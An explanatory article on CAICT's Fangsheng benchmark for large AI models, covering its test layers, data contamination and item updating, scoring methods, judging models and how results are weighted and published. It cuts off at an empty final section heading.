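# How CAICT's Fangsheng benchmark for large AI models is designed and scored

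## What Fangsheng is and what its layers test

Fangsheng (方升), or FactTesting in English, is a benchmark system for large AI models, with fixed tasks, rules and scores for comparing them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, runs it with the AIIA, an industry alliance.

The smallest unit of such a system is the test item, which is a question or task with a way to judge the answer. An invented example might ask how many boxes of 12 pens a teacher must buy if she needs 100 pens. The right answer is 9, because 8 boxes hold only 96. Several hundred items like this, mixed with questions on grammar, history or programming, make up a test set. In a round, the testers give a test set to a group of models, for example in the first quarter of a year, and score the replies.

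### Origin, name and versions

Work on Fangsheng began in 2024. By April 2025, testers had completed six rounds of testing, covering more than 200 open-source and closed-source models, according to Baidu Geek Talk's *What Do the Latest AIIA FactTesting Benchmarks Reveal* (2025), a post from the Chinese search and AI company Baidu. Baidu had a reason to publicise the benchmark, since its models topped the lists that spring.

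Accounts differ on who built the system. Baidu's post and Baidu Tech Salon's *Release of the 'Fangsheng' Large Model Benchmark Results (Q1 2025)* (2025) credit the AIIA, while CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2025), a research report on the AI industry, credits CAICT itself. Both can be true, because CAICT often works through the alliance. It launched a separate safety benchmark through the AIIA in April 2024, according to its *人工智能发展报告（2024年）* (2024), an earlier report on AI development.

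The name Fangsheng probably alludes to an ancient Chinese standard of measurement, though CAICT's industry report does not explain it. A *fangsheng* was a square measure of volume, and the state of Qin used the best-known one, a bronze vessel from 344 BC, as a standard for its units.

The industry report lists the system as version 3.0 but does not date the earlier versions. Individual tests can have their own version numbers. The coding test Fangsheng-Code reached version 2.0 in September 2026, according to ITBear's news item *方升-Code2.0发布* (2026).

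### What CAICT wants from the system

Fangsheng's stated aim is to be a comprehensive, fair, scientific, standardised and objective test system. CAICT wants benchmarks to guide academic research, help buyers choose products, support the use of AI in industry, assist regulators and track how models' abilities change. It also wants a long-term record of results on which officials can base industrial policy. As an example, it compares leading Chinese and foreign language models. The Chinese models were about level in basic abilities but clearly behind in reasoning, a pattern that a single total score would not have shown. CAICT treats the gap in reasoning as a main cause of the difference in overall ability.

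CAICT introduces Fangsheng after listing problems with the world's existing tests. It says most still resemble school exams, and testing in changing, realistic environments has barely started. Good test data is expensive to make and check, and judging quality takes many expert hours. Some developers cheat on leaderboards, and methods for detecting data contamination (test items that have leaked into a model's training data) are immature. Well-known test sets such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and AIME, a mathematics competition, concentrate on general ability and reveal little about how a model performs in real use.

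CAICT divides Fangsheng into four parts: an indicator system, test methods, test datasets and test tools. For the pen question, the indicator system would provide the category it counts toward, perhaps "mathematical reasoning". The method would determine whether the model may use a calculator, how many attempts it gets and whether "nine" is accepted in place of "9". The dataset would hold the question and its answer, and the tool would send the question to each model and record the reply. Changing any of the four can change a score even if the model stays the same. Two scores are therefore comparable only if the testers kept all four the same or know how the changes affected the scores.

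### The three layers

These four parts describe how the testing works. Sorting the tests into three layers helps show what a good score is evidence of: general capability, industry application and deployment. In the text of its industry report, CAICT instead groups Fangsheng's results by kind of AI: language models, multimodal models (which handle images or video as well as text), agents (which carry out tasks in several steps with software tools) and embodied AI (robots and similar machines). The sample tasks for the three layers are therefore illustrations, not items from CAICT's test sets, though two borrow their setting from cases in its report.

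The general capability layer covers abilities that aren't specific to any industry. These include most of the abilities that CAICT names in its summary of results, such as basic reasoning, following instructions, using several languages, and recognising scenes and actions. The pen question belongs to this layer, as does a request to summarise a news story in exactly three sentences without using numerals.

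The industry application layer adds the knowledge, materials and standards of correctness of a particular field. A suitable task would be to trace the boundaries between crystal grains in a microscope image of steel, checked against a metallurgist's tracing. CAICT describes a specialised model from the China Iron and Steel Research Institute that does this kind of work with over 95 per cent accuracy, whereas an industry benchmark would test many models on the same images under the same rules. None of the abilities in CAICT's summary is specific to a single industry.

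Deployment concerns a whole working system inside an organisation, meaning the model and the databases, tools, access rules and hardware around it. For example, when asked about a restricted file, a company's assistant passes if it withholds the contents from an employee who has no right to see them and gives them to a manager who does. CAICT has proposed a question-answering system with such access rules. A school-style exam of the model alone would not test whether these rules work.

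Agents and embodied AI do not fit neatly into one layer. Deep research, one of the agent abilities in CAICT's summary, is a general ability because it is useful in almost any field. But a model needs a search tool and a procedure for using it to do deep research, so the test measures a small working system.

A good result in one layer carries over to the next less than a ranking suggests. CAICT's 2024 report cites results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, where OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved 48.0 per cent when asked directly and the stronger GPT-4 solved 67.0 per cent. When developers placed GPT-3.5 in an agent workflow, which splits the work into steps and lets the model revise its output, it did better than GPT-4 had done alone. The models are old, but buyers may still find that systems rank in a different order from the models they are built on.

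Industry knowledge does not guarantee a successful deployment either. A model might answer every question about a blast furnace correctly and still be too slow or too erratic to help run one. CAICT warned in the same report that it was still unclear how to use large models well where users need explanations, fully predictable behaviour or real-time answers. It wrote that factories could not yet let output that is hard to explain directly control live production.

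A modest general score also doesn't rule a model out. CAICT suggested models of a few billion parameters, such as Alibaba's Qwen-7B, for simple tasks or devices with little computing power, and much larger ones, such as Qwen-72B, for work that demands strong reasoning. A buyer who considered only general capability would pay for the larger model in both cases. Low scores are most useful as a warning when the job depends on the ability the model lacks. For example, a model that often ignores instructions in general tests will probably also ignore them when a bank uses it.

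### What many dimensions add

Fangsheng's results come as separate scores for many abilities, an approach known as multi-dimensional coverage. CAICT combines them in a chart with two axes, the current level of an ability and the speed at which it is improving:

| Position on the chart | Abilities CAICT places there |
|---|---|
| Strong and improving fast | Basic reasoning, deep research, scene recognition, action recognition |
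| Weaker but improving fast | Planning and decision-making, physical manipulation by robots |
| Weak and improving slowly | Autonomous learning, human-machine interaction |
| Strong but improving slowly | Instruction following, use of several languages |

The chart describes large models in general, not any one product. It shows that models are already good at following instructions but still weak at autonomous learning, a difference that a single average score would hide.

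Adding dimensions to a benchmark adds information only to the extent that they measure different things. Suppose a benchmark has 20 dimensions, and the correlation between any two of them across models is r, where 1 means that the scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means that they are unrelated. A standard formula gives the effective number of independent dimensions as 20 / (1 + 19r). This is about 4 when r is 0.2, but only about 1.2 when r is 0.8, in which case the 20 scores contain little more information than one would.

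Each dimension also needs enough items. If a model answers 80 per cent of 1,000 items correctly, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way. Splitting the same items into 20 dimensions of 50 raises the margin for each to about 11 points, so an eight-point lead in one ability could be due to chance. More dimensions also make false alarms more likely. If each of 20 independent dimensions has a 5 per cent chance of showing a weakness that does not exist, the chance that at least one will do so is 64 per cent.

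Fangsheng's dimensions seem reasonably distinct, at least where the evidence allows a check. The basic ability and reasoning tests showed different gaps between Chinese and foreign models, and in the first quarter of 2025 a different Baidu model led each list. In its industry report, CAICT counts more than a million test entries for its safety benchmark but gives no count for Fangsheng, either in total or by ability. A reader of the chart therefore cannot tell how many tasks are behind the low position of autonomous learning.

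### The wider scope from 2025

Fangsheng's scope grew quickly. According to Baidu Geek Talk's summary, the 2025 plan added multimodal understanding, text-to-image generation, text-to-video generation, and a first attempt at testing agents. CAICT's later industry report also includes results for embodied AI.

These additions include test items with no single right answer. The pen question has one right answer that a program can check, and so do many questions about photographs. But thousands of different pictures would satisfy a request for a picture of a crowded night market. Researchers often evaluate generated images with FID, a statistic that compares a whole collection of them with a collection of real ones. CAICT considers FID inadequate because it captures overall resemblance but not fine detail or variety. Video also has to be judged on whether people and objects stay consistent from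 one moment to the next.

A test item for an agent includes a situation as well as a question. To test whether an agent can book a trip, testers have to supply a booking site, a budget and perhaps a sold-out train, then decide whether to judge only the finished booking or also the steps leading to it. The site must also behave identically for every agent for their scores to be comparable. CAICT said this kind of testing in a changing environment had only just begun, so its early agent scores deserve more caution than its language scores.

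### Where Fangsheng stops

CAICT has two other test programmes that are easy to confuse with Fangsheng. One is AISHPerf, short for Performance Benchmarks of Artificial Intelligence Software and Hardware, which measures how well chips and software perform when training and running a model. For example, AISHPerf would show if the same model answers twice as fast on one company's chips as on another's, whereas Fangsheng tests the quality of the answers.

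The distinction between AISHPerf and Fangsheng is now less clear because both test AI agents, though AISHPerf does so only for the upkeep of AI infrastructure. In June 2026, CAICT released AISHPerf 3.0 with two agent benchmarks, according to Science and Technology Daily's (科技日报) *中国信通院发布AI Infra运维领域首个评测基准* (2026). The first covers agents that write the small computing routines on which AI chips depend. The second covers agents that diagnose faults in computing clusters. Its 103 test cases, which experts selected and labelled from nearly ten billion real maintenance records, span 44 kinds of symptom and six types of chip, five of them Chinese.

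The AI Safety Benchmark, which CAICT started through the AIIA in April 2024, tests for harm. CAICT lists its main concerns as prohibited content, social ethics and data security, and the testers use more than 80 attack templates to try to trick a model into misbehaving. In programming, for example, a capability test such as Fangsheng checks whether a model can write working code. The safety benchmark has more than 15,000 items, across nine programming languages, that check whether a model will write malicious code under such attacks, so a model that programs well could still do badly on them.

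CAICT also reports safety results as risk grades. In July 2025, it graded 15 models from three Chinese companies, rating nine as medium risk and two as high risk, according to Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

CAICT's safety work and AISHPerf both overlap with Fangsheng's deployment layer. The safety work includes assessments of how often a model invents facts in a particular setting and what damage that could do, while AISHPerf covers speed on particular hardware. A hospital choosing a model to draft patient letters would need both kinds of evidence alongside a Fangsheng score, and would still have to test the finished system on its own records.

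## How changing the test items is meant to counter data contamination

Data contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or close copies of them. The model can then reproduce an answer it has seen before, so a correct reply no longer shows that it could have worked the answer out. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 283 benchmarks and named contamination as a cause of inflated scores. The usual remedy is dynamic updating, in which testers replace or vary the items between rounds so that memorised answers no longer help.

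Contamination is different from learning a subject. A model that has read thousands of arithmetic exercises may have learned to divide and round up, so it can solve the pen question for any number of pens. A model that has only memorised the answer for 100 pens, which is 9, may repeat it when the teacher needs 130 pens and the right answer is 11.

Developers can also tune a model to a known test format. If a test accepts only a bare number on the last line, training a model to end its answers that way will raise its score even if no test items have leaked and its arithmetic has not improved.

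In 钛媒体's article *大模型榜单，能不能信？* ("Can large-model leaderboards be trusted?"), Li Yan, a doctoral student at Beijing Institute of Technology, described two ways developers seek a high rank. Some train on the original questions or on copies with the numbers changed, which is contamination. Others work out which skills a test covers and generate similar practice material, like mock exams for students. This second method is a borderline case because it teaches some real skill, though perhaps a narrow one, and new test items written to the same plan would not expose it.

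Developers can tune a model to rank higher even on a leaderboard with no fixed test items. On LMArena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. According to 钛媒体, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick optimised for conversation reached second place there in April 2025, while the version that developers could download ranked 32nd. Meta had first privately tested at least 27 variants.

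### A worked example

The following figures are an illustration, not Fangsheng data. A model's true accuracy is 60 per cent, 30 per cent of the test items have leaked into its training data, and it gets 95 per cent of the leaked items right. Its score is:

0.70 × 60 + 0.30 × 95 = 70.5 per cent

The testers then replace a random half of the set with fresh items of equal difficulty. Leaked items now make up 15 per cent of the set, and the score falls to:

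0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × 95 = 65.25 per cent

The inflation has halved, from 10.5 points to 5.25, but the ranking may still be wrong. An uncontaminated model with a true accuracy of 65 per cent would score a quarter of a point lower than the contaminated one, despite being the better model.

Leaked test items raise a model's score by the share of items leaked multiplied by the gap between its accuracy on those items and its true accuracy, so weaker models gain more. If 30 per cent of the items leaked and models answered 95 per cent of those correctly, a model with a true accuracy of 40 per cent would gain 16.5 percentage points, while one at 85 per cent would gain 3. Contamination can therefore hide real differences between models.

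Replacing only half the set lets the testers check for leaks. The model in the example would score 70.5 per cent on the old half and 60 per cent on the new half. If the two halves are equally difficult, a gap that large suggests the model was trained on some of the old items.

### What CAICT has said about its items

CAICT calls Fangsheng's approach adaptive dynamic testing (自适应动态测试). "Dynamic" suggests a test set that changes over time. In exams for people, "adaptive" means that a computer chooses harder questions after right answers and easier ones after wrong answers. CAICT may mean this, or only that it adjusts the test set as models improve. ITBear reported that CAICT described a "dynamic" grading of difficulty at the launch of the coding test Fangsheng-Code 2.0, but did not mention any adjustment to individual models.

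The launch also gave some detail about the items, though only for coding:

1. **The item bank.** CAICT collected more than 5,000 items from real software projects. They cover writing code, fixing defects, writing unit tests and interpreting technical documents.
2. **The selection.** It has 287 selected test cases, sorted into basic, advanced and expert levels.
3. **New items.** It has arrangements with several leading technology companies to build data together. An expert involved in the work said that the team would keep adding difficult items, especially long tasks for agents.

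Cao Feng, a department director at CAICT's AI institute, gave three reasons for the new version: existing tests were too far from real development work, their data was uneven in quality, and they measured too little. Contamination was not among the reasons ITBear reported.

It is unclear whether CAICT uses the same 287 cases every time or selects new ones for each round. If it drew 287 at random from the bank of 5,000 each time, about 30 per cent of the bank would have appeared at least once after six rounds, since 1 − (1 − 287/5,000)⁶ is about 0.30. If it kept the same 287, no new cases would have appeared after the first round.

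Test items can leak each time they are used. To test a closed model, testers normally send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. Baidu Geek Talk reported that Fangsheng had already been through six rounds by April 2025.

ITBear does not explain how CAICT writes, synthesises or checks new items. CAICT also runs a separate programme, AISHPerf, which tests maintenance agents using records from one company, Infinigence (无问芯穹), after specialists have removed sensitive details, according to 科技日报. Private records are less likely than published exam questions to be in training data already, but Infinigence would have an advantage if it entered its own agent. Fangsheng-Code 2.0 has the same weakness if any company that supplies its data also builds coding models.

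These details may not apply to Fangsheng's language, image or agent tests. The size of their item bank and the rules for drawing from it are still unknown.

### Four ways to change a test

Testers can replace items, reword them, keep them secret or choose them by difficulty. Each method has a different weakness. CAICT has confirmed only some of these methods, and only for coding.

| Method | Applied to the pen question | Main weakness | Public detail on Fangsheng-Code 2.0 |
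|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing | Use a problem about train times instead | Developers can train on similar problems | CAICT plans to add items; no word on retiring old ones |
| Rewording | Change 100 pens to 130 | Developers can train on altered copies | None |
| Keeping secret | Publish neither question nor answer | Developers can record questions during a test | None |
| Choosing by difficulty | Drop it once every model gets it right | Does nothing about leaks | CAICT sorts cases into three levels |

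Choosing items by difficulty mainly solves a different problem, that of old tests becoming too easy. 钛媒体 noted that almost all leading models now score highly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that separated strong models from weak ones two or three years ago. In the simplest statistical model of testing, the information from an item is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. An item that an AI model has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly gives 0.25, about five times as much as one with a 95 per cent chance.

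Leaks also inflate scores more on harder items. If a model would otherwise answer an item correctly 20 per cent of the time, a leak that raises this to 95 per cent adds 75 percentage points. The same leak would add only 15 points on an item that the model already answers correctly 80 per cent of the time.

CAICT has approved of keeping test items secret. Its 2024 report described how MLCommons, an industry consortium, kept part of a safety benchmark hidden to make the results more trustworthy. The report did not discuss Fangsheng, so it is not evidence that Fangsheng's items are secret.

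### Evidence from LLMEval-Fair

A team at Fudan University has published much more about a similar design. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 60 Chinese and foreign models over 30 months with questions from a private bank. The team collected exam questions from Chinese universities, and two graduate students checked each one, which left 78,009. A language model then produced variants, for example by turning multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank ones, which brought the bank to more than 220,000 questions. The models ranked in the same order on the original and altered questions, and their scores did not differ significantly between the two.

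Each run used 1,000 questions, about 100 from each of ten disciplines, and each model took at least three runs. The system removed the answers, then sent the questions in a fixed order. The ranking stayed the same when the team drew new samples of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 questions, so random draws from a large bank can give stable rankings. This does not rule out contamination, because a leak spread evenly through the bank would also produce stable rankings.

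The team tested for leaks more directly by blanking out part of each of 1,000 questions and giving each model three attempts to fill the gap. It did the same with AGIEval and C-Eval, two public benchmarks built from exam questions. The table gives the number of successful completions.

| Model | LLMEval-Fair | C-Eval | AGIEval (Chinese) | AGIEval (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 179 | 224 | 248 | 179 |
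| DeepSeek-V3 | 80 | 136 | 153 | 97 |
| Doubao-1.5 | 76 | 117 | 105 | 66 |
| o3-mini | 75 | 45 | 74 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 62 | 86 | 54 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36 | 72 | 77 | 55 |

Zhang and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the public tests had leaked badly and that their own private bank resisted contamination. On average, the models completed 82 private questions, compared with 109 from C-Eval and 124 from the Chinese part of AGIEval. But they completed an average of 85 from the English part of AGIEval, almost the same as from the private bank, and o3-mini completed more private questions than public ones in every comparison.

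Some blanks are easy to guess, which would explain part of the private total. Some of the exam questions may also have been online before the team collected them, and keeping a question bank private cannot undo earlier publication. Fangsheng's coding items have the same problem if they come from open-source projects.

The evidence on rankings is weaker still. The team compared the order of six models on LLMEval-Fair and C-Eval and found a rank correlation of 0.657, where 1 would mean the same order. Six models are too few to tell how closely the two tests agree (p = 0.156). Zhang and colleagues linked the differences to contamination because the two models C-Eval most overrated, Claude Sonnet 4 and Doubao-1.5-Pro, also had the highest completion rates. Their table contradicts this, since DeepSeek-V3 completed more C-Eval questions than Doubao but ranked two places lower on C-Eval than on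 LLMEval-Fair.

Other testers rely mostly on new questions. *大语言模型推理能力榜* (蒋, 鲁 and colleagues, 2025), a University of Hong Kong test of 36 models in Chinese, reported that 90 per cent of its items were original or heavily adapted. That figure lets readers estimate the risk from leaked items, though it does not prove that none leaked. If the other 10 per cent had all leaked to the model in the worked example, its score would rise by 3.5 points. CAICT's launch details for Fangsheng-Code 2.0 included no such percentage.

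### Comparing scores from different rounds

Changing the items makes rounds harder to compare, because the new items may be easier or harder than the old ones. Suppose the fresh half in the worked example is easier, and the model gets 70 per cent of it right even though none of those items leaked. Its total would be 70.25 per cent, almost the same as the contaminated score of 70.5, so the testers might conclude that there had been no leak.

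One remedy is to keep some items, called anchors, the same in both rounds. If models do equally well on the anchors but worse on the new items, the new items are probably harder than the ones they replaced. Statistical equating then adjusts the scores for the difference. Testers can also run unchanged copies of old models on both sets, which is impossible with human candidates because they learn and forget. If those models average 62 per cent on the old set and 57 per cent on the new one, a simple adjustment would add five points to the new scores.

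Reusing anchor items gives them more chances to leak. The five-point drop could also mean that the old models had seen some of the old items. Testers can reduce these risks by using models trained before either set existed and by replacing the anchors a few at a time.

Zhang and colleagues instead divided each model's score by that of a reference model on the same questions. The reference model, Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro, scored 93.67 and GPT-4o scored 82.51, so GPT-4o's relative score was 88.09. This works if harder questions lower both scores in the same proportion. If a harder set lowered the reference model's score from 94 to 90 and a weaker model's from 82 to 70, the weaker model's relative score would drop from 87 to 78 even though its ability had not changed.

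CAICT wants a long-term record of results and charts how fast each ability is improving, so Fangsheng needs a way to compare scores between rounds that use different questions. Otherwise, a rise in scores could come from better models or easier questions. ITBear's report on Fangsheng-Code 2.0 doesn't mention anchor items or equating, which are used to make such comparisons.

### Checking a secret test

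Secret items are harder to leak, but outsiders cannot check them for wrong answers, ambiguous wording or a bias towards one company's models, so a developer that disputes its score cannot show that the test was at fault.

Testers can address much of this by publishing retired items. If they also publish a digital fingerprint of the test set before each round, readers can later confirm that the released items are the ones used in the test. Zhang and colleagues went further and released their entire bank of 220,000 questions. Other researchers can now check the work, but developers can also train on the questions, so future rounds will need new ones.

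An independent reviewer could audit the benchmark without making its items public, by signing a confidentiality agreement, inspecting a random sample and rerunning some of the tests. Readers would then have to trust the reviewer, who should have no ties to the companies that supply items or enter models. In the details that ITBear relayed about Fangsheng-Code 2.0, CAICT reported neither remedy and did not make clear whether the items are secret.

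## How answers become scores and published results

To place a model in a Fangsheng table, testers have to decide how to run it, judge each answer and average the results, and whether to combine its scores for several abilities into one total.

### Running the model

A language model can answer the same question differently each time because it picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Many models also have modes that allow longer reasoning before they answer. Arena (formerly LMArena) includes the mode in many entry names, such as "Gemini 4 Carbon (High)", which led the ranking in late November 2026 according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

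Code2Bench, a benchmark that uses real-world code, describes its test settings in a few lines. Its team set the temperature to 0, so that a model always chose the most probable next word, and counted only the first attempt at each task. It ran open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters on its own machines and the rest through their developers' official services.

Online services sometimes fail to reply, so testers also need a rule for failed calls. CAICT monitored 11 Chinese platforms that offered the model DeepSeek-R1 and found that the average share of successful calls rose from 87.01 per cent in February 2025 to 99.36 per cent in September. If testers count failed calls as wrong answers, a model that is right 60 per cent of the time when it replies would score 52.2 per cent at February's rate and 59.6 per cent at September's. If they repeat each failed call until it succeeds, the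 model would score 60 per cent at both rates. Baidu's two posts about Fangsheng's first-quarter 2025 round mention neither failed calls nor model settings.

A model's score also depends on how many times it attempts each task. At the launch of Fangsheng-Code 2.0, Cao Feng of CAICT said the focus had moved from whether a model can generate code to whether it can keep completing complex engineering tasks reliably. A single attempt at each task cannot measure that. A model with an 80 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in three attempts 99 per cent of the time, but all three times only 51 per cent of the time. Testers could report 80, 99 or 51 for the same model. ITBear's account of the launch does not give the number of attempts.

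### Judging the answer

The simplest scoring method is exact match, in which a program compares the reply with a stored answer. It takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but it works only for questions with one short right answer.

For code, testers can run what the model wrote and check the output, but the result is only as reliable as the checks. Suppose the program must calculate how many boxes of 12 pens a teacher needs. A faulty program might divide the number of pens by 12, drop the remainder and always add one. It correctly gives 9 boxes for 100 pens and 11 for 130, so it would pass a test that used only those two numbers. But it gives 13 boxes for 144 pens, when 12 are enough.

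Human judges can assess answers that no program can check, such as a summary or a picture. 蒋, 李 and 苗 (2024) tested 14 models in Chinese at the University of Hong Kong in January 2024 (*中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测*). They used human ratings for general language ability and for safety and responsibility, and the share of correct answers for professional subjects. They then weighted and combined the results.

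People disagree, though, so testers should report how often their judges gave the same verdict and compare that with chance. Two judges who each pass 80 per cent of answers at random would agree 68 per cent of the time. If they agree on 84 per cent, they are only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Style also influences people. 钛媒体 cites research in which users tended to prefer longer, more professional-looking answers. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that reached second place on LMArena gave long answers full of emojis, and fell to fifth when the site corrected for style.

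A judging model, which is a second AI model that marks the first one's answers, can mark thousands of answers quickly, but its mistakes can bias scores as well as add noise. If a judging model passed 90 per cent of good answers and wrongly passed 10 per cent of bad ones, a model with a true success rate of 80 per cent would score 74 and one with a true rate of 60 per cent would score 58, so a gap of 20 points would shrink to 16. If the judging model wrongly passed 20 per cent of bad answers from one company's models because of their style, a model from that company with a true rate of 60 per cent would score 62, four points more than an equally good rival.

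Testers can measure such errors by having people mark a random sample of the same answers. The choice of judge has mattered more since Fangsheng was extended to images, video and agents, where exact match is seldom possible. Neither Baidu's posts nor ITBear's report identifies who or what judges the answers.

### Fangsheng-Code 2.0 in detail

CAICT presented Fangsheng-Code 2.0 during the 2026 China International Fair for Trade in Services. The details are second-hand. They come from ITBear, which credits its report only to "the internet", and no CAICT announcement appears to be online.

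Cao criticized earlier coding tests for unrealistic tasks, uneven data and narrow measures. CAICT addresses the unrealistic tasks by taking its 5,000-plus items from real projects, and the narrow measures by using five groups of measures instead of correctness alone. How it addresses the uneven data is less clear, because ITBear describes the 287 test cases as "selected" without giving the criteria.

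Peng Xin, a vice-dean at Fudan University's computing school, said most existing test sets are more like contests of ability than stress tests of whether a model can do real development work. According to ITBear, this is why some models rank highly but struggle with large companies' complex code. The explanation is plausible, but ITBear cites no data for it. CAICT could test it by checking whether Fangsheng-Code scores predict success on companies' private code better than scores on older benchmarks do.

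A stress test also needs a pass mark. A bank that wants a model to repair its payment software needs to know whether the model is good enough, and even the best of ten models may not be. If CAICT publishes only a ranking, Fangsheng-Code will still only compare models with each other, though on more realistic tasks.

The four kinds of task need different scoring methods. For the writing and repair tasks, testers can run the code. They can score a model's unit tests, small programs that look for errors in other code, by checking that the tests accept a correct program and reject a deliberately broken one. Interpreting a technical document produces prose, so scoring it requires a person, a judging model or questions with fixed answers.

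ITBear names only three of the five groups of measures. The last column of this table shows judging methods that would suit them, but CAICT has not confirmed these methods.

| Group of measures | What ITBear lists | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Basic code quality | No details | Running the code |
| Engineering value | Company coding rules, automated code scans, ease of maintenance | Scanning software, plus people or a judging model for maintenance |
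| Efficiency and cost | Code produced per unit of time, use of resources | Timing and usage records |
| Two further groups | Not named | Unknown |

Correctness may be one of the two missing groups, or CAICT may count it under basic code quality.

The speed measure favors models that write more code than a task needs. If one model writes 200 lines in a minute and another does the same job in 40 lines in the same time, the first produces five times as much code, but its program will usually be harder to maintain. Counting completed tasks per hour would avoid this. ITBear does not say whether CAICT counts all code or only code that works.

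### From single results to an average

If Fangsheng-Code's 287 cases each end in a pass or a fail and a model passes 60 per cent, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 287) = 0.057, or about 5.7 percentage points either way

The margin is wider for any part of the test. If the three difficulty levels are equal in size, each has about 96 cases and a margin of 9.8 points. If each level is also split evenly among the four kinds of task, each group has about 24 cases and a margin of almost 20 points, so a claim such as "best at expert-level defect repair" would mean very little.

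These figures hold only if the cases are independent. Cases from the same software project often resemble each other, so one error about the project may cause a model to fail all of them. If the 287 cases came from 40 projects and results within a project had a correlation of 0.2, the overall margin would rise to about 8.5 points.

How the 287 cases relate to the 5,000 items therefore affects how precise a score is. The cases may be a selection from the items, as AISHPerf's 103 maintenance cases were selected from a far larger pool of records. But ITBear's wording could also mean that each case combines several items, about 17 on average, or that the cases and items are separate collections. If a score is based on all 5,000 items as separate pass-or-fail tasks, its margin of error is only 1.4 points.

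Because both models face the same cases, comparing them requires knowing how many cases they got different results on, as well as each model's margin. Suppose model A passes 172 of the 287 cases and model B passes 158, a lead of 4.9 points. If their results differed on only 46 cases, with A passing 30 and B passing 16, the margin on the lead is about 4.6 points, so A is probably better. If their results differed on 100 cases, with A passing 57 and B passing 43, the margin is 6.8 points and the lead could be luck. CAICT could publish the number of cases on which two models differed without revealing the cases.

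Testers also have to choose what to average. If 200 of the 287 cases were basic, 60 advanced and 27 expert, a model that passed 170, 30 and 9 of them respectively would score 72.8 per cent with every case counted equally. Averaging the three levels' pass rates would give 56.1 per cent, because the 27 expert cases would then count as much as the 200 basic ones.

ITBear does not say how many cases Fangsheng-Code has at each level or how their results are averaged. By comparison, Google DeepMind (2025) defined the overall score of its FACTS benchmarks for factual accuracy as the average accuracy on the public and private sets across four benchmarks.

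### Weighting different abilities

Testers who want a single total must decide how much each ability counts. In this invented example, model A is excellent at general tasks but weaker at industry tasks, while model B is equally good at both.

| Model | General | Industry | Total at 60/40 | Total at 40/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 78 | 72 |
| B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

A leads if general tasks receive more than half the weight, and B leads if they receive less. Both rankings are valid, because a company that wants a general office assistant might prefer the first set of weights, while a steelworks might prefer the second.

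A real ranking came close to such a reversal. In July 2026, SuperCLUE, an independent Chinese benchmark, tested 12 Chinese models. Agent coding counted for 25 per cent of the total score, mathematics for 18 and task planning for 9, while scientific reasoning, following precise instructions and avoiding invented facts counted for 16 each. 快科技's *中文大模型谁最强？* (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max came first with 71.48 points and Moonshot's Kimi-K3 second with 70.68, although Kimi led in coding by 75.79 to 68.42.

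By those figures, Qwen averaged about 72.5 on the other five abilities and Kimi about 69.0. If SuperCLUE had given coding 35 per cent and reduced the other weights in proportion, Kimi would have won by 71.4 to 71.1. 钛媒体 complained that independent testers control their own weights and scoring rules with limited transparency. SuperCLUE also controls its weights, but it publishes them, so readers can work out how much first place depends on the weighting.

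Fangsheng-Code's measures also use different units, so testers must put a pass rate and a cost on a common scale before they can add them. One common method gives the cheapest model 100 points and the most expensive 0. If the cheapest model costs 1 yuan per task and the most expensive costs 5, a model that costs 2 yuan gets 75 points. If another company enters a model that costs 17 yuan, the 2-yuan model rises to almost 94 points even though its cost hasn't changed. A fixed price scale would prevent this.

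CAICT calculates at least one total. It wrote in its industry report that, according to Fangsheng's data, the overall ability of leading language models was 30 per cent higher in December 2025 than at the end of 2024, but it gave no weights with that figure. ITBear also gives no weights for the five groups in Fangsheng-Code and does not say whether CAICT combines them.

### Publishing the result

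CAICT's 30 per cent is also hard to interpret because it could be a relative increase or a rise in points. If the average score had been 50, the first would bring it to 65 and the second to 80. In the same sentence, CAICT gives "over 50 per cent" for multimodal understanding, which could be a gain or a score. CAICT also gave no margin of error, although it gave one for a forecast elsewhere in the report. It expects the power of the world's largest computing clusters to grow about 4.2-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.1 to 5.3.

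The results for the first quarter of 2025 were instead split into separate lists for basic ability and reasoning, which avoided the need to weight one against the other. Wei Kai, who heads the AIIA's overall working group, presented them at the alliance's plenary meeting in Nanjing on 9 April. Baidu's Wenxin 4.5 came first in basic ability and its Wenxin X1 came first in reasoning, according to Baidu Geek Talk and Baidu Tech Salon.

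Someone choosing a single model would want to see both lists in full, including where Wenxin 4.5 ranked in reasoning and where X1 ranked in basic ability. Baidu's posts give neither rank and no scores, and no full table from the AIIA or CAICT appears to be online. Baidu released both models on 16 March, so the testers either finished testing them within 24 days or had access before the release.

The posts also don't state how many models took part in that round. The figure of more than 200 covers all six rounds since 2024. The number matters because the top score in a large field usually reflects luck as well as ability. If 20 models each had a true pass rate of 60 per cent on a 287-case test, and chance affected their scores independently, the highest score would average about 65 per cent.

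Arena handles small gaps better in its rankings. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 points, plus or minus 5, from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 1505, plus or minus 4, from 72,099 votes. IT之家 treats gaps within the margin of error as ties. On Arena's scale, a two-point lead means users would prefer the first model in about 50.3 per cent of direct comparisons, so even a real lead of that size would make no practical difference.

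To interpret a claim such as "first in reasoning", a reader needs to know the exact version and settings of the model, how many models were in the round, how many test items and attempts there were, and how the answers were judged. The score should be published with its margin of error and the scores of the nearest rivals, and any total should be published with the weights used to calculate it. CAICT could publish all of this without revealing any test items.

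## How the benchmark is meant to serve standards

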